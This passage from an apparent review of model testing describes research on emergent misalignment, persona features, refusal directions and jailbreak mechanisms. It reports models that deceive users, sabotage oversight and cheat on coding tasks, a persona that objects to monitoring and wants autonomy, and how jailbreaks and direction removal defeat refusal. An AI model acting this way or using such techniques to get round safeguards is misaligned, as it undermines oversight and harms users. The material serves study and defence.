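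If the runs had fallen into these groups at random, three or more of the six models would have been this consistent only about 3% of the time. So the model probably influences the choice. But runs of the same model started from identical instructions, with sampling randomness at or near its minimum, so they were likely to resemble each other anyway.

The division into three groups is less certain than the differences between models. Szeider doesn't describe a rule for sorting the runs or a second person who sorted them independently. Szeider classed one of Grok's runs, a system for simulating emotions, as a project while noting its philosophical undertones. With only 18 runs, another reader might reasonably have found two or five groups.

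### Style or conduct

Much of this evidence concerns the topics and style of models' writing. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the differences between its models' conversations amount to personalities or only to trained habits of style. A tester cares mostly about conduct, such as whether an agent follows its instructions, reports its errors and leaves other people's files alone. Two agents could differ in style, such as in which emoji they favor, and do all of these things equally well.

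The distinction isn't always sharp. An agent that drifts into spiritual poetry during a job has stopped doing the job, and one that starts its own project when instructions are unclear may use resources nobody meant it to use. Of these findings, Szeider's groups are the closest to modes of conduct because they describe how agents spend their time, but those agents could only write notes and send messages. Berczi and colleagues measured what the model said it would do as ruler of the world, which is weak evidence of what an agent with tools would do.

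In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested how deeply models adopt such personas. They had models play historical figures, including Charles Darwin, and used probes to check whether the models' activations represented the figures' outdated beliefs as true. Prompts, biographical facts and fine-tuning on in-character answers all changed what the models said but hardly changed the probe readings. On a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on a character's answers raised the score for that character's false beliefs by only 0.05. When challenged, the fine-tuned model stood by those beliefs 14% of the time.

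A shallow persona can still do harm while it lasts, and the probes may measure how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether the model treats it as true. But Sturgeon and colleagues also tested versions of the models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. In the Llama version, false claims about historical atrocities moved up by 0.28, and the model defended its false claims 56% of the time.

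## Narrow training that brings out a broadly harmful persona

Sturgeon and colleagues found those deeper changes in models with emergent misalignment, broad harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow harmful task. Jan Betley and colleagues first reported it in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with insecure code that the user didn't ask for. The resulting model also praised dictators and recommended crimes when people asked about subjects unrelated to code.

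Betley and colleagues also trained comparison models. Some learned from secure code, and others learned from the same insecure code but with requests explaining that it was for a security course. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that neither kind showed the same broad effect, so the insecure code can't be the whole explanation. What the examples suggest about the assistant also seems to matter, since an assistant that provides insecure code for a course is helping a student, while one that provides it without being asked is quietly harming a user.

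*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the original model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. Later summaries give other figures, such as 50% in *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026). These rates are hard to interpret without knowing which questions were asked. The comparison with educational code also differs between models. When Nadaf repeated both kinds of training on Qwen2.5-14B, the educational versions gave misaligned answers slightly more often (4.5% to 8.0%) than the insecure ones (1.8% to 5.2%).

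According to the persona selection model, each training example in which the assistant slips a security flaw into a user's program makes a malicious character more likely, because a helpful assistant would rarely do this and a malicious one might. If all harmful training brings out the same character, a tester could add one "harmful persona" to the list of modes and check for it after every round of training.

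### A feature for a toxic persona

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for this character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features, with 2.1 million features learned from ordinary pre-training text. They ran the original model and nine misaligned versions on 44 questions and ranked the features by how much more active they were in the misaligned versions. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent.

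The strongest of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering toward it made the original model answer like a cartoon villain, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature also responded to jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a persona. In their main comparison, the increase in its activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one.

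The ten features were chosen for their power to cause misalignment, so the villainous answers alone are weak evidence. The other results are more convincing, because a feature that merely made text sound nasty would not necessarily have reversed the effects of training on bad car-repair advice. But an autoencoder built before fine-tuning would miss a new feature that the fine-tuning created, even though it can show that an existing one has become more active.

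Experiments with reinforcement learning also suggest that the persona existed before the training. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a score for each answer instead of an example to copy. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong or insecure answers, and it too became misaligned. It sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. A score carries far less information than 6,000 written answers, so scoring is more likely to bring out a pattern the model already has than to teach it a new one.

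### Similar directions from different data

Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on different kinds of bad advice. They found the direction of the change in each model's activations by subtracting the original model's average from the misaligned model's average. Nadaf reports that the directions for different training sets had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Each activation has 5,120 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a similarity within about 0.014 of zero.

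They also tested whether the direction matters for behavior by removing it. If v is the direction, scaled to length 1, each activation h becomes

h − ⟨h, v⟩v,

which sets its projection onto v to zero. Removing the direction in every layer cut one model's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. The same direction removed 90% and 78% of the misalignment in two models trained on other data. These are large effects, but all the models started from the same original, so the results can't show whether unrelated models share a harmful persona.

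The similarity extends to individual attention heads. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a small Qwen model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports recommendations. For each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one moved the original model's activations in the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. If each top five had been drawn at random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three would be below one in a thousand.

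Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's output.

| Training data | Misaligned answers before | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine questions. The medical model still gave more than half of its misaligned answers, so these heads can't be the only cause of the behavior.

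Nadaf provides the best evidence that the persona exists before the harmful training. Nadaf had an ordinary Qwen2.5-14B read the same responses twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the responses were identical, any difference in the activations reflected who the model took the speaker to be. The main differences for four subjects, including code, overlapped far more than expected by chance.

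Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tune, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow task. Removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. When Nadaf added the directions to the original model at increasing strengths, the rates of misaligned answers were 0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, with no clear point where the harmful persona began.

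Removing the directions after harmful training eliminated only about a third of a model's misalignment. The persona may therefore be necessary for the change but not explain everything the changed model does. Alternatively, removal may work less well after training.

### The case for a short list

Beckmann and Butlin make the clearest argument that a model has only a few personas. They ask the philosophical question of what in a language model could count as a single mind. A persona is a good candidate only if it has a recognizable boundary. Their argument has three steps.

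On one account, persona vectors act as gateways, meaning that moving a model's activations along one of them changes its behavior on almost every subject. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files. When asked whom it would invite to dinner, the model then named Hitler. Training on file deletion can't have taught the model about dinner guests, so the ability to give that answer must already have been in its weights, and fine-tuning only had to make it accessible. In the simplest case, fine-tuning adds a fixed vector b to every activation. If b = αv for some persona vector v, this is exactly equivalent to steering the model along v.

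Beckmann and Butlin argue that these vectors form a space with few dimensions, citing the study of 275 characters by Lu and colleagues. They acknowledge that such a space could still contain many personas.

The last step is therefore the important one for testing. They propose that the space contains basins that a model enters easily and leaves with difficulty, and they name three candidates:

- **The assistant.** Post-training concentrates the model's behavior here, and it takes pressure from a conversation to move the model away.
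- **The "evil" persona.** Training on very different harmful data leads to it, and once a model has entered it during a conversation, other researchers found it hard to steer back.
- **Aura.** This is the philosopher David Chalmers's name for a persona that describes itself as conscious. Users have reported meeting it after long conversations. When James Chua and colleagues trained a model on 600 short answers claiming consciousness, it also began to object to monitoring and to want autonomy.

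Beckmann and Butlin treat the hundreds of other characters a model can play as shallow roles on top of a deeper persona. For example, an assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model in which researchers have induced Voldemort more deeply does not. If they are right, a tester could ignore most characters and check three personas.

Beckmann and Butlin also tested how a persona persists. When a model produces a token, it uses stored activations from earlier in the conversation. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had become Aura. Without changing any of the text, they moved the stored activations for the model's own replies about 15% toward the assistant persona in 16 layers. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one called itself a language model every time. On twelve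 further questions, asked ten times each, the edit lowered a judge model's rating of how much the answers sounded like Aura from 5.5 to 2.1 out of 9.

So a model's past persona can influence its present one through stored activations, which would help a persona last. But this was one conversation with one model, and Beckmann and Butlin call the results preliminary. The experiment also doesn't test for a boundary. If Aura were a basin, small edits should have little effect until one was large enough to push the model out, and a single edit of 15% can't show whether such a threshold exists.

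Beckmann and Butlin found that while Qwen processes a user's message, its position on the Assistant Axis hardly depends on which persona has been writing the replies. They suggest that the model uses the axis to represent the user during those turns. Testers who use the axis to track the model's persona should therefore measure its position only while the model is writing.

The evidence for basins is weakest on whether models stay in them. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position depended mostly on the latest message, and that ordinary how-to questions could gradually bring Qwen back from a role. In a strong basin, the model's previous position should matter more. There is better evidence that models stay in the evil persona, but most of it comes from training, which changes the weights. A model that stays evil because its weights have changed isn't stuck in a basin the way a model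 with its original weights could be.

### Several kinds of harm

Wang and colleagues found that different harmful training sets led to different misbehavior, whereas much the same behavior would be expected if there were one evil persona. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violations of privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. The ten features also had different effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased recommendations to break the law but not factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire could produce factual errors. No model's pattern of misbehavior matched that of any single feature.

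*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, August 2026) reported a similar search in four open models. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, the three strongest features each produced a different kind of misalignment in answer to the same question: fantasies of world domination, strict rules about how men and women should behave, and calls for mass mobilization. Each feature produced misaligned answers more than 30% of the time, more often than any of the harmful fine-tunes of that model.

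Randomly chosen features almost never produced coherent misaligned answers, so the effects were not a general result of disturbing the model. But we can't infer the number of harmful personas from the number of features that worked. Vetter and colleagues picked 126 candidates, partly by reading descriptions of them, and 25 worked, four to nine in each model. A different autoencoder or different choices could have given another count. Most of the features that worked also involved seeking power and treating ethical limits as obstacles, so they may be separate modes or aspects of the same one.

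In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea of a shared direction. They extended the comparison beyond bad advice and rewrote some training sets in a different format, for instance by turning bad medical advice into computer functions that return it.

| Training sets compared | Model | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| medical advice and financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
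| medical advice and insecure code | Olmo | −0.04 |
| medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | Qwen | 0.80 |
| medical advice and the same advice written as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| medical advice and the unpopular tastes written as code | Qwen | −0.12 |

The direction learned from medical advice was more similar to the one learned from a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos than to the one learned from the same medical advice written as code. Some of the earlier agreement between directions therefore probably came from the format of the training data, since all those sets consisted of ordinary questions and advice. Changing the format without changing the content also reduced misalignment by about half on average.

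Removing a misalignment direction found in one model can make another model more misaligned. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Li and colleagues reduced this to 1.30% by removing the model's own misalignment direction, but when they instead removed the direction found in a model trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.28%.

They also argue that emergent misalignment differs from playing an evil character, which should make a model about equally harmful on every question. For each of several hundred test questions, they measured the distance between its activation in the original model and the average activation for the training data. After harmful training, models gave the most harmful answers to the questions closest to that data. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always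 falls as distance grows.

To check this, they told four original models to act evil. The correlation averaged only −0.08 but varied widely between models, with +0.69 for Gemma and −0.66 for Olmo. Olmo's correlation after harmful training was almost the same (−0.65), so the comparison is good evidence against a simple evil persona in some models but not in Olmo.

The effect of distance is still a serious problem for a tester, because it means the harmful mode isn't uniform. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. Even tiny changes to a question matter. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of eight questions, which left the meaning essentially intact. The average harmfulness of the answers to a question varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. A tester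 who tried each question in only one form could easily have missed the problem.

### Damage to the other personas

Harmful training may damage a model's ability to keep its characters apart, which would be worse than selecting a bad character. Costa and Vicente (2026) argue this in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They had models play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants, and answer 30 moral questions on a scale from 0 to 5. Each character answered each question ten times.

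After training on insecure code, the characters became cruder and less consistent. GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19% in the original model. In 109 of 3,000 combinations of character and question, its repeated answers differed by at least four points, which never happened with the original model. It could still follow instructions, since it looked up numbers in a table correctly all 300 times.

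Harmless data can cause much of this damage too. Training on secure code also raised GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings, to 48%. Across four models, a measure of consistency fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code. So even harmless fine-tuning can make a tester's earlier results for a persona unreliable.

Costa and Vicente also looked for signs of the collapse in the activations of a large Qwen model. They calculated the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions carry the differences between characters. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, the ratio is

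(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Three equal variances give a ratio of 3. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give 100/66, or about 1.5, because most of the difference lies along one direction. Shifting every character by the same amount, such as a uniform move toward evil, would not change the ratio.

In the final layer, training on insecure code lowered the ratio by 10.5% from the original model's, about seven percentage points more than training on secure code did. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only half a point. With one training run for each kind of data, this is modest evidence. The questionnaires are stronger evidence that personas lose detail, but Costa and Vicente accept that a model could both lose detail and move toward a darker character.

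### How suddenly the change comes

If a model moved abruptly from one persona to another during training, that would be some evidence of a gap between them. Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with a rank-1 adapter, a very small add-on that can push activations along only one direction. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) reports that these models learned the misaligned direction within a narrow window of training steps. Turner and colleagues called this a phase transition, the term for sudden physical changes such as water freezing.

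Arnold and Lörch (2025) studied the timing with order parameters, which in physics are quantities that show which phase a material is in, as magnetization does for iron. They compared order parameters for the model's behavior with the gradient norm, the overall size of the training signal used to update the weights. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, behavior changed well after the gradient norm had peaked. The peak could therefore serve as an early warning, but testing the model only at the peak would miss the later change in behavior.

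The lag also shows that not everything changes at once. The way researchers count misaligned answers can make the behavioral change look more sudden than it is. A common rule counts an answer as misaligned if a judge model scores its alignment below 30 out of 100. If the scores fall steadily from 60 to 20, the count stays at zero until they drop below 30, then rises sharply.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) saved copies of several models every five steps during 40 steps of training on insecure code. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill. Five steps is an eighth of the training run, so the copies are too far apart to show whether the change was sudden. But they show that two copies with almost the same skill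 at the task can differ greatly in their other behavior.

### Testing after fine-tuning

A list of modes made before fine-tuning may therefore be wrong afterwards. The default persona can change, a rare persona can become common, and characters that used to differ can become more alike. The risk applies to any company that fine-tunes a tested model on its own data, even if it keeps the same harness and system prompt.

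Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations before training to partly predict how it would answer each question after training. A tester can use these predictions, along with the distance measure, to choose which questions to try first, but these methods can't rule out harmful answers to the remaining questions.

Internal features can also give an earlier warning than behavior. Wang and colleagues varied the proportion of incorrect examples in the training data. Mild misalignment appeared in their tests when about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the models still passed every behavioral test.

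The damage is easy to reduce but harder to undo completely. Training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score from roughly 15% to 0.1%. Training it on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, but the model remained more likely to write insecure code. A developer who checked only the general questions would have concluded that the model had returned to its old state.

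Some harmful training doesn't bring out the familiar evil persona. Wang and colleagues also tested models that had learned to cheat on real programming problems. These models scored zero on the main misalignment questions, so a tester looking for the evil persona would have passed them. But the models deceived users more often and were more likely to sabotage oversight, and the toxic persona feature had become more active in one of them.

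## Refusal and jailbreaks: one switch or many

A jailbreak prompt can bring out harmful behavior in a model that had no harmful training. The jailbreaks used to test the Assistant Axis gave the model a persona. Others reword the request, disguise it as a programming exercise or add a string of apparently meaningless characters. If they all cause the same change inside the model, a tester can add one "jailbroken" mode to the list and learn to recognize it. Otherwise, each kind of jailbreak could need its own mode.

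### One direction in 13 models

Early evidence suggested that refusal has a single switch. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model's activations, they found a direction that separates harmful from harmless instructions. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests too. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction made the models answer many harmful requests that they had previously refused.

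These experiments showed that the direction affects behavior, because adding it was enough to cause refusal and removing it often prevented refusal. They don't show that a single mechanism controls refusal. Several mechanisms could depend on the same direction, just as lamps with separate switches all go out when a building's main power cable is cut.

Removing the direction that was supposed to control refusal didn't always stop a model from refusing, either. With the developer's standard system prompt, the altered Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of test requests, compared with 62.9% without it. The system prompt made little difference for the Qwen models.

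### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions that meet two requirements. Adding more of the direction must make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it must make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. They found many such directions, which form cones.

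A cone is easiest to picture on a flat sheet of paper. Suppose each activation is a point on the sheet, and the model becomes more likely to refuse if the point moves east or if it moves north. If every direction in between works too, the refusal directions fill the quarter of the sheet between north and east. This quarter is a two-dimensional cone. It contains every direction of the form

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂,

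where b₁ points east, b₂ points north, and λ₁ and λ₂ are zero or positive but not both zero. Northwest is outside the cone because part of that movement is away from east, which could weaken refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Even a two-dimensional cone contains infinitely many directions, so the number of dimensions isn't a count of switches. Directions sampled from cones with more dimensions worked less reliably, so the maximum number of dimensions depends on how weak an effect the researchers accept.

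To find out whether a model has several separate refusal mechanisms, the researchers needed to know whether the directions work independently. Even directions at right angles, like east and north, can affect each other, because later layers of a network can mix them. Suppose a point is 4 units east and 6 north. Removing the eastward part leaves the point 6 units north. But if the next layer sets the new northward value to the average of the two numbers, that value will be 3 instead of 5 because the eastward part was removed.

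The same thing happened in the real models, so Wollschläger and colleagues defined a stricter test. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged in every layer considered. They searched for refusal directions that come close to passing this test and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect grew as they removed more of these directions together, which suggests that the directions influence refusal in at least partly different ways.

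The number of independent mechanisms is unknown. Each new direction had a weaker effect than the earlier ones, either because models have only a few such directions or because the search gets harder. Every search also used the same target answers, which could have hidden other mechanisms.

A tester would also want to know whether ordinary text can affect these directions, since editing activations might produce states that no prompt could reach. Wollschläger and colleagues found strings that considerably weakened one independent direction, and the model then complied with 36% of harmful requests. They had selected the strings partly for producing compliance, so the weakened direction may not be the only reason they worked.

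### Refusing for different reasons

A model may refuse because a request is unsafe, because it can't do the task, or because the request leaves out something important. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including mistaken refusals of harmless requests. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly at right angles.

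Adding any of these 11 directions still had much the same effect. Joad and colleagues tested Gemma on 200 requests, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each group. With any one of the directions added, the model refused at least 92% of both groups. The researchers describe this as a single control knob.

At that strength Gemma was refusing nearly everything, so the directions had little room to differ. Joad and colleagues also tried weaker steering and saw a similar trade-off, although some directions took effect more gradually. The one clear exception among the other models was in Qwen 7B, where the direction for incomplete requests left both refusal rates at about 50%, their starting level.

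When the researchers removed the direction for safety refusals, those refusals largely disappeared, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Sparse autoencoders identified a small core of features common to many kinds of refusal, along with many features specific to one or a few kinds.

The added direction also affected the reason the model gave. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly reports that adding a direction derived from refusals based on missing knowledge made a model more likely to cite ignorance, while adding one derived from safety refusals made it more likely to cite danger. The reason matters when testing agents, because an agent that declines to delete a database for lack of a tool may delete it once someone provides the tool. A tester who recorded both kinds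 of refusal as "refused" would miss this risk.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

A model that answers a harmful request may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for this difference in model activations in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Chat software adds a few formatting tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. At the last token of the message, harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model refused them, while at the last formatting token, requests clustered by whether the model refused.

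Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction from the earlier position and a refusal direction from the later one. In Llama 2, the two have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so to tell them apart, the researchers asked the model whether a harmless request, such as one about making a cake, could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

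This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model judges a request. The result for the refusal direction is less clear, because "No" is both the right answer about the cake and a word typical of refusals. In a published exchange with a reader, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the refusal direction may mainly make the model produce words with a negative meaning. If so, the push toward "No" could have hidden some change in the model's judgment.

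Either way, the distinction between harmfulness and refusal helps detect jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the activations still marked the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that uses the harmfulness signal and ignores whether the model refuses. It caught 75% of jailbreaks that persuade Qwen2 to comply, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text, caught 17.8%.

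### Do different jailbreaks work the same way?

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) compared 25 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests in four models. For each of the more effective types, they calculated a jailbreak vector, the average change in the model's activations when they added the jailbreak to a request. Most pairs of vectors had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6.

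Ball and colleagues call this considerable similarity, while Joad and colleagues see substantial differences in the same range. Both descriptions are reasonable. Suppose each vector has length 1 and is the sum of a part s that all the vectors share and a part of its own that is perpendicular to s and to every other vector's own part. The cosine similarity between any two vectors is then |s|², so a similarity of 0.5 means the shared part makes up half of each vector's squared length.

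Ball and colleagues then subtracted one jailbreak type's vector while the model ran on successful jailbreaks of many types. With most vectors, fewer than 5% of the jailbreaks still worked, and the least effective vector left 14% working. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left 57% to 71% working. The jailbreak vectors therefore share a component that affects behavior.

They also found that most successful jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal in the model's activations, but jailbreaks that lowered it more did not have higher success rates. They took their main measurement at the end of the instruction, where the signal may reflect refusal more than harmfulness. When they averaged over all the tokens instead, the drop was smaller in three of the four models.

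The strongest evidence that different jailbreaks work through separate mechanisms comes from *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods, and trained probes to predict from a model's activations on the prompt whether an attempt would succeed. On methods included in the training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three of the five models and at least 70% for the other two. The researchers then retrained the probes with each of the ten most successful methods left out in turn, and tested them on the missing method. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The probes transferred better to unseen methods in a Mistral model with little safety training.

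A probe can fail on a new jailbreak method even if all jailbreaks share a mechanism. Suppose one method works in 90 of 100 attempts and another in 10 of 100. A probe that only recognizes which method was used can predict success for the first and failure for the second and be right 180 times out of 200, but it has learned nothing that helps with a third method. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have missed universal features.

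The two studies can also both be right. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal is above 5, and this signal equals the harmfulness signal minus any pressure to comply. A plain harmful request has a harmfulness signal of 8 and no pressure, so the model refuses. Rewording the request lowers the harmfulness signal to 3. Adding a persona instead leaves the harmfulness signal at 8 but adds 5 of pressure. The refusal signal is 3 in both cases, so the model complies.

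Adding 4 units to the refusal signal would stop both jailbreaks, as in the experiments by Ball and colleagues. But a probe that had learned from rewordings to look for a low harmfulness signal would miss the persona jailbreak, as in the experiments by Kirch and colleagues. The jailbreaks have different causes but share a last step. Adding the 4 units would also make the model refuse a harmless request with a refusal signal of only 2.

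### Newer evidence

Some defenses from 2026 transfer much better than those probes. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes one that adjusts selected attention heads. When trained only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, compared with 96.6% when its training included two kinds of jailbreak. This suggests that many jailbreaks leave some common sign of harm in the activations, but they may still make the model fail in different ways.

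*BASIS* (2026) reports good transfer for probes that detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. In Qwen3-8B, probes trained on one of six types of injection also detected the other five. But these probes only had to detect attacks, while those of Kirch and colleagues had to predict whether an attack would work.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest picture of how jailbreaks differ. It measures the harmfulness and refusal signals in Llama 3.1 8B, before and during the reply, for three kinds of successful jailbreak.

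| Request | Harmfulness before the reply | Refusal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain harmful request | high | high | high |
| harmless request | low | low | low |
| jailbreak using a persona | high | low | high |
| jailbreak using rewording | low | high | high |
| jailbreak disguised as code | low | low | moderate |

Before the model replies, the three jailbreaks occupy three different regions of the plane, so "jailbroken" isn't one internal state. The persona result fits the worked example, but the rewording result doesn't, because the model complied despite a high refusal signal. So this signal can't be the only switch, at least in the late layer where Chua and colleagues measured it.

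The researchers chose three attacks, so finding three regions doesn't show that there are exactly three modes. A fourth attack could fall between those regions or somewhere else. The recovery of the harmfulness signal during the reply may also look stronger than it is, because they measured each kind of request at the token where its signals peaked. Still, a monitor that reads activations during the reply could catch some jailbreaks that looked harmless at the start.

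The same kind of attack can also affect models differently. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) compares the 100 most likely openings of a reply to a plain request with the most likely opening after an attack. Across nine kinds of attack on Gemma 4, 75.6% of the high-risk openings were new, meaning they weren't among the original 100. In Qwen 3.8, 56.7% were among the original 100 but became risky only after the attack. These percentages depend on the cutoff, since fewer openings would count as new if the list had 200. But the difference between the models means a tester can't assume that an attack works the same way on another model.

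### A list of attacks is a list of inputs

Testers already have good lists of jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) sorts single-message attacks into four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms, and gives each attack one label based on its main mechanism. This makes results easy to compare, but the boundaries come from the labeling rule. For example, an attack that combines a persona with code gets only one label, regardless of how it affects the model's activations.

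In the W-method's terms, these attacks are input sequences, and the tester doesn't know which state each one leads to. Seventeen kinds of input could lead to one state, three, or hundreds. The tester could distinguish the example machine's states with the sequence ab. The nearest equivalent here is to measure the harmfulness and refusal signals, which differ between some jailbreaks, so the states are partly identifiable. But the reworded requests show that a tester who knows the refusal signal can still predict the wrong reply.

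Known jailbreaks are easy to reproduce, so testers can trigger the failures they cause, but nobody can count the failures still to be found. *DoubtProbe* (2026) describes the range of possible jailbreaks as open-ended and hard to list in advance, and attackers can keep adding to it. For instance, a complete list of short attacks would leave out many-example prompts, which work by building up evidence over a long context.

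The boundary between refusing and complying is also of limited use for identifying a model's internal state, even when a reply clearly does one or the other. In the worked example, the model complies whenever the refusal signal is 5 or less, and endless combinations of harmfulness and pressure produce such a signal.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) argues against discrete failure modes because jailbreak activations move smoothly from a harmless-looking region in an early layer to a harmful-looking one in a later layer. This is weak evidence, since a smooth path through the layers could still end in one of several separate regions. No study covered here has looked for gaps between such regions using a broad sample of jailbreaks.

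A tester also can't treat "jailbroken" as a uniform mode. In tests by Ball and colleagues, jailbreaks based on meaningless strings worked on 86% of requests to Vicuna 13B but only 13% of those to MPT 7B. Even within one model, a method that works on one harmful request may fail on another.

An average over many attacks can hide these differences. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to link its harmfulness and refusal signals, so that either one would trigger a refusal. Across four kinds of attack, the average success rate fell from 43% to 9%. It fell from 65.5% to 1% for attacks that reword requests to be more persuasive, but only from 35% to 29% for attacks that disguise requests as code. The code attacks accounted for more than three quarters of the remaining successes. Before the fine-tuning, they had barely activated either signal, so linking the two had little effect on them.

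## The same model in different roles, tasks and languages

The fifth condition, uniformity, includes the assumption that a model behaves the same way when it does a job as when it gives advice about it. This assumption can fail without a jailbreak or any harmful training, so a tester who has checked only the model's advice can't be sure how it will do the job itself.

In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested for 20 patterns of behavior, such as taking financial risks, obeying others and keeping things organized. They used four kinds of prompt, which they call registers. In first-person prompts, the model says what it would do in a given situation. In daily advice, it helps a user with an everyday problem. In task advice, it recommends a way to do a job, and in task execution, it does the job.

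Each of Liu and colleagues' 3,200 scenarios offers two sensible ways to act. In one, six bags of groceries stand on a kitchen counter and floor, and the model can either unpack and sort them or leave everything in the bags and take things out as needed. A model's score for organization is the share of scenarios in which it picks the organized option, and its 20 scores make up its profile. Liu and colleagues call each option a behavioral mode, which is a narrower use of the term than applying it to a pattern that recurs across many inputs. Because the model has to pick one option, their data can't show whether it would naturally do something in between.

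Within a register, the profiles were very stable. When the researchers split the scenarios for each pattern in half, the profiles from the two halves had an average correlation of 0.93. For full-length sets, the correlation would be about 0.96.

Between registers, the same model's profiles correlated at only 0.76 on average, ranging from 0.37 to 0.97. The profiles for the two kinds of advice were the most alike (0.89), while the first-person and task profiles were much less alike (0.63). Two measurements of an unchanged profile should correlate at about 0.96, so sampling noise can't explain these differences.

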